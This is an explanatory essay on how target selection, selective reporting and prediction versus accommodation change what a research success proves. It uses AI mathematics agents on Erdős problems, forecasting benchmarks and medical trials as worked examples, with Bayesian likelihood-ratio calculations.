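# How the choice of a research target changes what a success proves

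## Why does it matter how a research target was chosen?

A research target is what researchers try out a method on, such as a conjecture, a dataset, a group of patients or a language model. Success on the target is evidence that the method is good, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how the researchers chose the target. Statisticians, epidemiologists and philosophers of science have long studied this problem. It also matters in artificial intelligence, because the people who build an AI tool often decide where to demonstrate it.

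Aletheia is a Google DeepMind agent that writes and checks mathematical proofs. In December 2025 a team ran it on all 700 problems then marked open in a public database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported five seemingly new solutions, three of which settled only part of a problem. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), gives the number as four. In February 2026 an overlapping team gave an improved Aletheia ten questions that professional mathematicians had set in a public challenge called First Proof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported six solved, one of them disputed. The first result is five out of 700 and the second is six out of ten, a difference that a reader who saw only the numbers five and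 six would miss.

Selection doesn't explain all of that gap, because the February agent was also better and the questions were of a different kind. The Erdős team published its whole tally. Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and human graders reached a verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. If the team had published only its best result, a proof for problem 1051 in the database, without mentioning the other 699 problems, no reader could have distinguished its report from that of a team that was given problem 1051 and solved it at the first attempt. The proofs would be identical, but the second team would have given much better grounds for expecting Aletheia to solve the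 next problem.

A few terms help distinguish the two situations. The technique is the method, tool or model whose worth a result is supposed to show, here Aletheia. The target is the problem someone tries it on, and a success is an outcome on the target that meets some criterion, such as a correct proof of what Erdős intended. The selection rule is the procedure, stated or not, that determines which targets are tried and which results are reported. The real Erdős team's rule was to try everything marked open and report every result, while the imaginary team's was to try everything and report only the best. The denominator is the number of targets attempted, including failures. The imaginary team did not report it.

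### Four claims that rest on "it worked"

People use a success to support at least four different claims:

1. The technique can work at least once.
2. It works on most targets of a kind.
3. It beats the alternatives.
4. It helps with a problem that someone has.

All of these except the comparison with alternatives come, more or less, from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), she complained that writers on development policy slide between "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us", sometimes within one sentence.

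The choice of target has little effect on the claim that a technique can work at least once. Aletheia's proof for problem 1051 is valid whether the team tried one problem or 700. In August 2026 OpenAI released results of its then unreleased model Astra on ten open problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that all ten came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The certificates show that the ten proofs are correct, but they don't include the number of problems tried, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Experts can check a proof by itself, but in many fields a success is a noisy measurement. A team that takes enough noisy measurements will eventually get a good one from a useless technique, so in those fields even the claim that a technique worked once is unsafe.

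A list of successes gives much weaker support to the claim that a technique works on most targets of a kind. Without the number of attempts, readers can't work out the success rate, and the targets on which a technique succeeds tend to be odd ones. Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers were mathematically empty because they solved a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems it did resolve had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. A list of successes drawn from a large pool therefore over-represents misprints, forgotten questions and easy cases.

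Researchers can make a method appear to beat the alternatives by choosing which datasets to test it on. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) measures this effect for methods that predict how a series of numbers will continue. With a free choice of just four datasets, about as many as most studies in that field use, an advocate could present 46% of the methods as the best available and 77% as among the top three. This is possible because each of these methods has some datasets that happen to suit it, and the advocate needs to find only four. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of such datasets, demonstrates the same problem with a deliberate hoax. Its "new method" for judging how alike two series are discards the first quarter of each and then applies the standard measure. The hoax method beat the standard measure on all twenty hand-picked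 datasets but did poorly on the full archive.

Cartwright's example concerns the last claim, that the technique helps with a problem someone has. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu combined feeding, health measures and the education of mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. The Bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. After six years, according to an assessment by Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common in the project areas as outside them, although mothers and other carers there had learned more about feeding children.

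A little algebra, which Cartwright supplies, locates the trouble. Let Y be the outcome for one person and X the treatment, and suppose that

Y = a + bX + W,

where b is how much the treatment does for that person and a and W cover everything else. A randomised trial, which assigns people to treatment or control by lot, measures the average of b among the people in the trial. But b is not a constant of nature. It bundles together all the supporting factors without which the treatment cannot act, and these vary between people and between places. Coincidence aside, the average carries over to another population only if the supporting factors occur there in the same proportions. A researcher who picks a site where they are plentiful will therefore measure a large effect, measure it quite correctly, and still know little about the effect anywhere else.

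### Ways of choosing a target

Selection rules vary a great deal in detail, but most of them combine a few basic ways of settling on a target.

- To suit the technique: researchers pick a case on which they expect the technique to do well. Medicine does this openly in efficacy trials, which, as *Tempering implementation optimism* explains, enrol carefully selected participants under ideal conditions to learn whether a treatment can work at all. (A whole field that does it without noticing is searching where the light is.)
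- After seeing results: researchers try many targets and then decide which ones to report. The hoax method's twenty datasets are an example.
- By outside demand: someone other than the technique's developers sets the target because they need or want it solved. The First Proof questions come close, since they arose in the mathematicians' own research, though the mathematicians had already found proofs and were holding them back.
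- By pre-registration: researchers put the target, the method and the criterion of success on a public, dated record before they see the results. Clinical researchers do much of this when they publish a trial's protocol in advance, as in *Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS) compared to treatment as usual*, the plan for a trial of a therapy for suicidal patients.
- By benchmark adoption: a field compares its techniques on one fixed set of targets. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models the same 68 open Erdős problems and the same budget of $300 per problem; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.
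- By random sampling: researchers define a population of targets and draw some of them by lot. Seventy problems drawn from a hat would have given the Aletheia team a fair, if rough, estimate of its success rate on all 700 for a tenth of the computing.

Random sampling is the only one of these that largely by itself supports "it works on most targets of a kind". Cartwright (2011) allows the same exception for medical trials in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*. She argues that a trial's result carries over if the participants are a representative sample of the people to be treated, and otherwise warrants only "it works somewhere". She adds that such samples are hard to find. A "randomised" trial doesn't necessarily have one, because the word refers to how treatment is assigned among the people enrolled, and the researchers may have enrolled them in any way.

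Ways of choosing a target can also be combined. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, picked the 68 benchmark problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and every model was then tested on the same 68. Astra's 3% is therefore its success rate on hard, interesting problems, and its rate on the whole database could well be higher. First Proof combined the ways differently in its two rounds. In the first, the organisers released questions for anyone to work on, without enforced rules or official grades. For the second, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they made a formal benchmark and tested and graded four AI systems themselves.

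How much a success proves depends on whether the target was fixed before the results were known, which is a separate matter from whether the problem or the technique came first. Aletheia existed before anyone showed it the First Proof questions, so the work was technique-first, but the organisers had fixed all ten targets before there was a result to look at. Problem-first work can still have its target chosen after the results are known. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team that studies what goes on inside AI models, recommends a problem-first order in which researchers choose a proxy task (a measurable task that stands in for the real goal) and try the simplest methods on it before inventing new ones. This is sensible advice about how to find a useful method, but a less scrupulous team could follow it on five proxy tasks and write up only the one that came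 out well.

### The Texas sharpshooter

The standard example of choosing a target too late is a man who shoots at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around each bullet hole, and shows his neighbours the result as proof of his aim. Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* traces the story to the logician John Venn, whose 1866 version has a man with an old fowling-piece and a chalked door. The earliest version with a Texan that Decision Science News found is from 1977, when Seymour Grufferman used the story to criticise reports of leukaemia clusters. Investigators had noticed a few cases close together and then chosen the district and time span to include them.

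Cancer clusters show how often choosing a target after looking at the data can produce a false finding. Gawande (1999), in *The Cancer-Cluster Myth*, reports a calculation by Raymond Neutra, then California's chief environmental health investigator. California had 5,000 census tracts, and a typical cancer registry lists eighty kinds of cancer. By chance alone, about 2,750 of the tracts should show a statistically significant excess of at least one kind. If each cancer has a one in a hundred chance of a false alarm in a given tract, and the eighty are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Residents of any tract who pick the cancer after looking at the cases are therefore more likely than not to find a significant excess.

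A success can still be strong evidence when the target was chosen after the results were seen. In the Turkish village of Karain, doctors found 25 cases of a rare lung cancer among fewer than eight hundred people, more than seven thousand times the expected rate, and traced them to a mineral in the soil. Luck would not produce an excess that large, however the boundary around the cases was drawn. Selection weakens the evidence more when a weak technique or chance could easily have produced the same report, and the likelihood ratio quantifies this.

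In 44 BC, Cicero described a different archer, one who shoots at a mark all day and sometimes hits it. He chooses his target honestly but can still deceive people by leaving out his misses. Bayesian Spectacles points out that the Texan cheats more efficiently, because he needs only one shot. The Texan's counterpart in research is a team that looks at what its technique produced and then claims that this was the problem it had set out to solve. Cicero's archer is probably more common in research. The hoax method's datasets and the 700 Erdős problems all existed before anyone tried the methods on them. A count of the attempts would have exposed the selection in both cases, but a record of when the targets were set would not have.

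### Targets, analyses and publications

Researchers can also select among analyses, meaning ways of attempting or scoring a target, and fixing the list of targets does not prevent this. First Proof shows the effect separately from the choice of target, because Google's team reported on all ten questions. It ran two versions of Aletheia, one of which answered four questions correctly and the other five, counting the disputed answer to Problem 8. The headline figure of six comes from taking the better answer to each question. Feng and colleagues disclose this, and they remark that letting human experts pick the best of many attempts would offer "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability. The total also depended on the scoring rule. Five of seven experts accepted the proof for Problem 8, and they disagreed mostly over how much detail a "correct" proof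 may omit. Requiring unanimity would have reduced the total to five.

Selective publication comes later, when a researcher, a journal editor or a company's press office decides which finished studies the public will see. In the Erdős study, Feng and colleagues complain that the case for AI "accelerating science" often consists only of positive examples, each a task that AI did faster than a person would have. Each example may be accurate, but they leave out the hours that mathematicians spent checking wrong proofs or searching old journals for a result the AI had repeated. Twenty teams could each take a single target set by somebody else and analyse it exactly as they had promised. If only the team that succeeded published, its readers would still be in the same position as the neighbours at the barn.

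## How much can the choice of target change the weight of a success?

The strength of a success as evidence depends on how much more often good techniques produce such successes than weak ones do. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let G be the hypothesis that a technique is good, W the hypothesis that it is weak, and E the evidence. Then

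P(G | E) = P(G) × P(E | G) / P(E),

where P(G | E) means the probability of G given E. The same equation holds with W in place of G. Dividing the first by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(G | E) / P(W | E) = [P(G) / P(W)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | W)].

The left side is the odds that the technique is good after someone sees the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes as how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its rival does. A ratio of 1 should leave opinions unchanged. *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) reports a common convention that a ratio above 20 is strong evidence and one between 3 and 5 is weak.

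### One target or ten

Suppose a good technique succeeds on 60% of targets and a weak one on 10%, and outcomes on different targets are independent. These percentages are arbitrary, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of selection.

If a team names one target in advance, tries it and succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6. A reader who began with even odds should now assign a probability of 6/7, about 86%, to the technique being good. A failure would have a ratio of 0.4/0.9, about 0.44, and would lower the reader's probability from 50% to 31%.

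Now suppose that the team tries ten targets and announces only that the technique succeeded somewhere. A good technique fails on all ten with probability 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand. A weak one fails on all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so it succeeds at least once 65% of the time. The ratio is

(1 − 0.4¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1.5,

and the reader who began at 50% should stop at about 61%. The announcement is worth little because a team with a weak technique could usually have made it too.

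If the team reveals that it succeeded on exactly one of the ten, the evidence turns against the technique. For a good technique this outcome has probability 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, because the single success could fall on any of ten targets and the technique must fail on the other nine. For a weak technique the probability is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹. The tens cancel, and the ratio is

6 × (0.4/0.9)⁹ ≈ 0.004.

A weak technique produces exactly one success in ten tries 39% of the time, while a good one does so about 0.16% of the time. The success multiplies the odds that the technique is good rather than weak by 6, but each of the nine failures multiplies those odds by 0.44, so together the failures far outweigh the success.

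| Targets tried | Good technique succeeds at least once | Weak technique succeeds at least once | Ratio for "it succeeded somewhere" | Ratio for "exactly one success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 65% | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 0.000001 |

If a team tries twenty targets and announces only its one success, a reader who doesn't know how many it tried may assume it tried just one, and use a likelihood ratio of 6 instead of 1.1. If the team had also disclosed its nineteen failures, the reader would have all but ruled out the technique.

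The same arithmetic applies when different teams make the attempts. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived this ratio for a question that several teams study independently, counting a statistically significant result as a success. In his example, geneticists test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. Each study has a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so one significant result makes a link about 12 times as probable as before. If ten teams test the same link and at least one gets a significant result, Ioannidis says the link becomes only 1.5 times as probable, although his formula gives about 2.5 with these inputs.

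Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where more teams compete. Goodman and Greenland objected that he had calculated the weight of learning that "one or more studies were positive", not the weight of any particular study. Taken alone, a significant result from a given study supports its hypothesis equally well however many other teams are studying the same question. Their arithmetic is right, but it applies only to a reader who came to that study without regard to its result. If someone hears about a study because it succeeded, Ioannidis's calculation applies instead.

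Several successes are harder to get by selection than one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cases where at least a given number of studies succeed. With the 60% and 10% success rates used here, "at least three of ten" has a ratio of 14, because a weak technique has only a 7% chance of at least three successes. But "exactly three of ten" has a ratio of 0.74, so it counts slightly against the technique. The vaguer statement is more favourable because the technique may have succeeded on six.

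### Easy targets and hard targets

A team can also change the two success rates by choosing an easier or a harder target. If the target suits the technique so well that a weak version succeeds 90% of the time and a good one 95%, a success has a ratio of 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, even if the team named the target in advance and tried no other. On a very hard target, where a good version succeeds 20% of the time and a weak one 0.1%, a success has a ratio of 200. A failure there has a ratio of 0.8/0.999, about 0.8, so it is only weak evidence against the technique.

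Swapping success and failure in the hard case gives an easy target that is just as useful. If a good technique fails only 0.1% of the time and a weak one 20%, a failure has a ratio of 1/200 and a success a ratio of only 1.25. So failures are informative on easy targets and successes on hard ones, because an outcome can have a large ratio only if a weak technique rarely produces it. If weak techniques produce an outcome nine times in ten, its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1, however good the good technique is.

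Political scientists use the same reasoning when they test a theory on a single historical case. *Justifying Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Integrated Inferences*, describes a "smoking gun" test, where passing is especially strong evidence for a hypothesis, and a "hoop" test, where failing is especially strong evidence against it. In *Case Studies*, Levy recommends "least-likely" cases, in which a theory's success would be surprising, and calls the logic "the Sinatra inference", after the song about how someone who makes it in New York can make it anywhere. The likelihood ratio alone doesn't justify expecting the theory to succeed everywhere else.

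Raising the standard for success has much the same effect as choosing a harder target. Goodman and Greenland calculate this effect for a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold, which results would pass 5% of the time if there were no effect. A result that passes this threshold is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. For a threshold that results would pass by chance once in a thousand times, the ratio is 274.

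A large ratio depends heavily on the small number in its denominator, which is hard to estimate. A target may look difficult but have stayed unsolved mainly because few people tried it, as Feng and colleagues concluded about the Erdős problems that Aletheia resolved. If a weak technique's real chance of success on such a target is 5% rather than 0.1%, the ratio falls from 200 to 4.

Hard targets also give some protection against selective reporting, but less as the number of targets tried grows. If a team tries ten of the very hard targets and reports only that it succeeded on at least one, the ratio is (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/(1 − 0.999¹⁰), or about 90. With 700 such targets it is about 2, because even a weak technique would then have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

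A reader who knows that the team tried ten hard targets may learn more from the best result than from a single attempt. A good technique will succeed on at least one of the ten 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single target, and failure on all ten has a ratio of 0.11, which is substantial evidence against the technique. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove more generally that the highest results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the data are distributed.

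### The evidence includes the reporting

In the calculations for ten targets, the evidence E was "a team that selects in this way reported a success", which is not the same as "the technique succeeded on this target". Philosophers dispute how far the history of a choice is evidence at all. The Monty Hall problem illustrates the difference between the two propositions. A game-show contestant picks door 1 of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show that the car isn't there, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

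Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, solves the puzzle by asking how probable the host's action was for each possible position of the car. The contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors, and he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he never opens that door. The likelihoods are 1/2, 1 and 0, so the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3 and the contestant should switch. In the "Monty Fall" version, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens a door. If it is door 3 and the car is not there, doors 1 and 2 are equally probable and switching gains nothing. The contestant sees the same thing in both versions, but the probabilities differ because the second host opened the door by accident.

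A team that publishes one of its successes is in a similar position to the host. Suppose it tries ten targets, picks one of its successes at random, and publishes a success on target 7. Naming the target doesn't restore the ratio of 6. If a team with a good technique succeeds on target 7, it has about six successes in total, so it publishes that one about one time in six. If a team with a weak technique succeeds on target 7, it has fewer than two successes on average, and often only that one, so it publishes it about 65% of the time. The ratio is therefore 6 × (1/6)/0.65, which brings it back to about 1.5.

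In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) state the general condition: someone who learns a fact from a report can ignore how it came to be reported only if the report was equally probable in every state of the world in which the fact is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition, which statisticians call "coarsening at random", holds rather infrequently. It holds for a team that promised to report on target 7 whatever happened, but not for the team that picks among its successes, because the chance of a report on target 7 then depends on what happened on the other nine targets.

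The same report can count for or against a hypothesis, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, a speaker flips a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. After ten flips, the speaker reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth were heads. The essay says the probability that the coin is the heads-heavy one "could be almost anything". If the speaker had promised in advance to report on those three flips, the likelihood ratio is 2³ = 8 in favour of the heads-heavy coin. If the speaker would have named any three heads that turned up, it is about 1.4. If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the ratio is 2³/2⁷ = 1/16, which favours the tails-heavy coin.

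Explaining this to readers may not correct their beliefs. In *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, Wilcox (2024) uses Monty Hall problems to describe people who recognise that evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than another, yet don't raise their probability for the first.

### When the selection rule is unknown

Readers often can't tell whether a team tried one target or ten, but they can assign a probability to each. Suppose a reader thinks that, whatever the quality of the technique, the team is equally likely to have named one target in advance or to be reporting the best of ten. The probability of a reported success is then ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9999, or 0.80, for a good technique, and ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.65, or 0.376, for a weak one. A reported success is therefore about 2.1 times as likely with a good technique as with a weak one.

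If a reader thinks it equally likely that the team searched through ten targets or tried only one, the ratio is much closer to 1.5 than to 6, because a success is evidence of a search. A search through ten targets nearly always yields something to report, while a single attempt often doesn't. If the reader also gave the technique even odds of working, the success should raise the probability of a search from 50% to about 70%. Even a 10% suspicion of a search would reduce the ratio from 6 to 4.1.

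The calculation also assumes that teams with good and weak techniques are equally likely to search. This probably gives a success too much weight, since a team whose technique works has less need to search. In the extreme case, every team with a good technique names one target and every team with a weak one searches through ten. A reported success then has a ratio of 0.6/0.65, about 0.92, and is slight evidence against the technique.

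Economists have studied the same problem as a game. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender may run additional experiments, and a receiver learns of each one only if the sender discloses its outcome. A receiver with a "naive belief" uses only the disclosed outcomes, while a more suspicious one suspects that the sender has hidden others. A team may persuade suspicious readers more effectively by showing them some failures. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender can do nearly as well as possible by making a possibly inflated claim and disclosing a large enough set of data that looks as it would if the claim were true.

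In the model used here, such a team would report six successes in ten tries, the typical result of a good technique. Taken at face value, that result is about 1,800 times as likely with a good technique as with a weak one. But if the team picked the ten from a hundred attempts, a weak technique would have produced at least six successes 94% of the time, and the true ratio is about 1.06. Reporting the number of tries is therefore reassuring only if that number includes everything the team tried.

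Some readers may not want to assign probabilities to how a team behaved. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives a worst-case method for them. It treats the choice of what to reveal as a game between a quizmaster and a contestant, and looks for the update that limits the contestant's expected loss whatever the quizmaster does. Readers can also be cautious in a cruder way, by using the lowest ratio given by any selection rule that seems possible. A reader who thinks the team tried at most ten targets would then use 1.5.

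### Two ways that selection does harm

The choice of targets can make success easy to achieve without merit, and it can make the targets tried unrepresentative of the ones people care about. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 handwritten registers, 100 clean and 900 water-stained, and a company offers a program to transcribe them. In one demonstration, the archivist draws ten registers by lot. The company runs the program on all ten and shows the archivist one accurate transcript without mentioning the other nine registers. The ten registers represent the archive fairly, but the transcript has a ratio of only 1.5, because a weak program would usually have transcribed at least one of the ten accurately too.

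In another demonstration, the company names a single clean register in advance, promises to publish the result either way, and succeeds. As evidence that the program reads clean registers well, this success has the full ratio of 6. If skill with clean pages is unrelated to skill with stained ones, the success has a ratio of 1 for the 900 stained registers, which means it is no evidence about them. A program that can read 60% of the clean registers and 10% of the stained ones will transcribe only 15% of the archive.

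The two problems have different remedies. A full count of attempts would fix the first demonstration, where the registers were already drawn at random. The second already had a full count, so its remedy is to draw the register at random.

Goodman and Greenland give a medical example of the second problem. In a trial of a heart drug, the effect on deaths is not statistically significant, but the effect on heart function is highly significant. The investigators publish only the result for heart function. Goodman and Greenland argue that this doesn't misrepresent the evidence about heart function, though it may lead readers to assume that the drug also prevents deaths. They acknowledge that the harm is worse if the question is whether the drug has any effect at all, since each outcome measured then adds another chance of a false success.

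### Where independence fails

Moonesinghe and colleagues acknowledge that treating studies as identical is a simplification. Treating them as independent is also a simplification. If the ten targets are close copies of one another, trying all of them amounts to trying one. Reporting only the best of the ten then barely weakens the evidence, and the ratio stays near 6. But ten successes out of ten would also have a ratio of only about 6, whereas with independent targets the ratio would be 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

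The ratio of 0.004 for "one of ten" is much too low if the failures share a cause. Nine failures from a single fault, such as a file format the technique couldn't read, count roughly as one. The ratio then becomes 6 × 0.44, about 2.7, and the evidence favours the technique again.

A shared cause of success can be more misleading. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scoring is broken and passes every answer. For a single success, this lowers the ratio only from 6 to about 5.5. For ten successes out of ten, it lowers the ratio from 60 million to 1.6, because a weak technique is far more likely to get that result through a scoring fault than in any other way. Researchers can remove this doubt by checking the scoring, but not by collecting more successes on targets that share it.

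Teams also revise their techniques between attempts. If a team changes its method after each of nine failures and succeeds on the tenth target, the failures shouldn't count in full against the final version, because earlier versions produced them. The success has a ratio of 6 for the final version if the team fixed that version and committed to reporting the tenth result before trying the tenth target.

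## If the result is the same, why should the history of the choice matter?

A team's promise beforehand to report a result changes neither the technique nor the result, so it may seem odd that the promise should make a success count for more. Philosophers have argued about the same puzzle since the 1840s, mostly in connection with theories. They say that a theory accommodates a piece of evidence if its author designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. They disagree about whether predicted evidence confirms a theory better than accommodated evidence does, the question with which Mark Rubin begins a commentary on the philosopher Pekka Syrjänen.

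The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by luck, and must therefore be true. Mill replied that fulfilled predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientific thinkers.

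In 1921 John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill and explained why Whewell's view is tempting. People who propose a hypothesis before the data come in usually have some reason for it, drawn from what they already know, while people who propose one because it fits the data may have no other reason. Hypotheses that make successful predictions therefore tend to be better supported, but the extra support comes from the earlier reason, so a pure guess gains no support from being made before the data come in.

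Keynes is clearly right when the result is a theorem, since a checked proof is valid no matter how many other problems the prover failed to solve. But the failures matter to a reader who wants to know how good the prover is.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gives an example in which timing does seem to matter. Someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times while a subject records the results, which look random. Asked to state the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, the subject reads back the 99 she recorded and adds that the hundredth will be heads. In another version, the subject states all 100 outcomes, including heads for the hundredth, before anyone tosses the coin. The first 99 tosses then come out exactly as she said.

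Both subjects assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses match it. Yet the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at around one half when the subject had recorded those 99 tosses, and at near certainty when the subject had predicted them.

Bayes' theorem supports them. Maher assumes, for simplicity, that a subject either has a perfect method or is guessing at random. Suppose the prior probability of a perfect method is one in a billion. A guesser calls 99 tosses correctly with probability 1/2⁹⁹, so the predictor's record multiplies the odds of a perfect method by 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, which raises them to more than 10²⁰ to one in favour. The recorder would have been right about the 99 tosses with or without a method, so her record has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that she is right about the last toss stays at about one half.

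Some philosophers had argued that the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, so timing can't affect it. Maher accepts the premise but points out that the evidence can include the fact that someone made a prediction.

Maher thinks that chemists reasoned like this about Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged 62 known elements and described three unknown ones that would fill gaps in the pattern. Chemists were sceptical until others discovered two of the three, gallium and scandium. Then they expected the third to be found too. Adding two elements to a list of 62 could hardly have changed so many minds, so Maher concludes that the chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted them. This history is disputed, and Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, find it still unclear how much the predictions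 persuaded chemists and how much the table's fit with known facts did.

Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin example, and the intuition disappeared. In his version, the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both subjects expect the pattern to continue. Now the recorder's forecast seems about as trustworthy as the predictor's, although the order of events is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange explains that a random-looking sequence appears to be an "arbitrary conjunction", a string of claims in which the truth of one is no reason to believe the next. If someone correctly predicts 99 of them, the claims are probably connected in a way we hadn't noticed. With alternating tosses, anyone can see the pattern, so we learn nothing new from the prediction.

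### What prediction is a symptom of

Lange's version is a problem for strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better evidence in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that strong predictivism gives a "rather mysterious" importance to how a hypothesis came into existence, a factor that current theories of justification leave out. Most predictivists now defend the weak view, that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible, but they disagree about what that something is.

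Maher thinks the history matters because a successful prediction suggests a reliable method of producing hypotheses. Peter Lipton thought it matters because it can show that a theory wasn't fudged to fit the data. *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, by Schindler, quotes Lipton's description of a scientist accommodating known data, who knows the required answer and "does whatever it takes to get it". Someone who doesn't yet know the answer has no motive to bend a theory towards it. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the data but little else that anybody believed about matter.

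Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the danger in random error. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, including points that measurement errors have put in the wrong place, and it will then do badly on the next point. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it is a score devised by Hirotugu Akaike:

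score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of quantities in the model that the modeller can adjust. Each additional one must raise the log-probability of the data by more than 1 to be worth including. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie builds her theory from all of it, while Penny builds hers from part of it and predicts the rest. If a reader can calculate both scores, knowing who predicted what adds nothing. If the reader can't see the theories or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a sign that she has not overfitted.

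Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. A theorist has good aim if her way of choosing theories reliably leads her to the truth. Suppose her theory fits the data. If she did not design it to fit, the match is evidence that her aim is good. If she did, the design already explains the match, and her aim could be good or bad. White regards this as a strong form of predictivism because even fully informed scientists cannot directly see how reliable their instruments and standards of reasoning are, so they can always learn something from a successful prediction.

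Accommodation has an advantage too. A scientist who already has a theory may be tempted to invent or adjust data to suit it, while one who builds a theory around existing data has no such motive. Dellsén argues that accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate, but allows that prediction may be better in other respects. In Schindler's survey of 492 scientists and 86 philosophers, most natural scientists and philosophers favoured theories that had predicted new phenomena, while social scientists did not.

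### Severe tests

Facts used to build a hypothesis can still support it. The philosopher Ronald Giere once argued that they cannot, because they never had a chance of refuting it, but Deborah Mayo gave a simple counterexample. A teacher averages every student's score on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and claims that the result is the class average. The teacher built the claim entirely from the scores, so it was bound to fit them whatever they were. The scores still support the claim, because if the class average were any other number, they would show it.

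Mayo's criterion is severity. A test of a claim is severe to the extent that the claim would probably fail if it were false. The teacher's claim passes about as severe a test as possible, even though it was built to fit every score.

Mayo contrasts this with a study of infants that looked for links between many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. The investigators compared so many pairs that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If they had reported the strongest as findings, they would probably have had something to report even if no link was real. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently in the two examples. Mayo replies that both definitions express one idea.

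A team that tries its technique on ten targets and announces one success has run a test like the infant study's. The weak technique in the earlier example would pass that test 65% of the time.

Hunting for patterns may sometimes be less harmful than Mayo supposes. In *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (2022), Syrjänen points out that a chance correlation does damage only if it looks plausible. If a psychologist's data linked people's confidence in their own abilities with indecision, colleagues would suspect a coincidence. Fewer spurious findings would pass this plausibility check in fields with well-established general theories, such as physics. The check is much weaker for claims about techniques, because almost any target on which a technique succeeded can be presented as a natural one to have tried.

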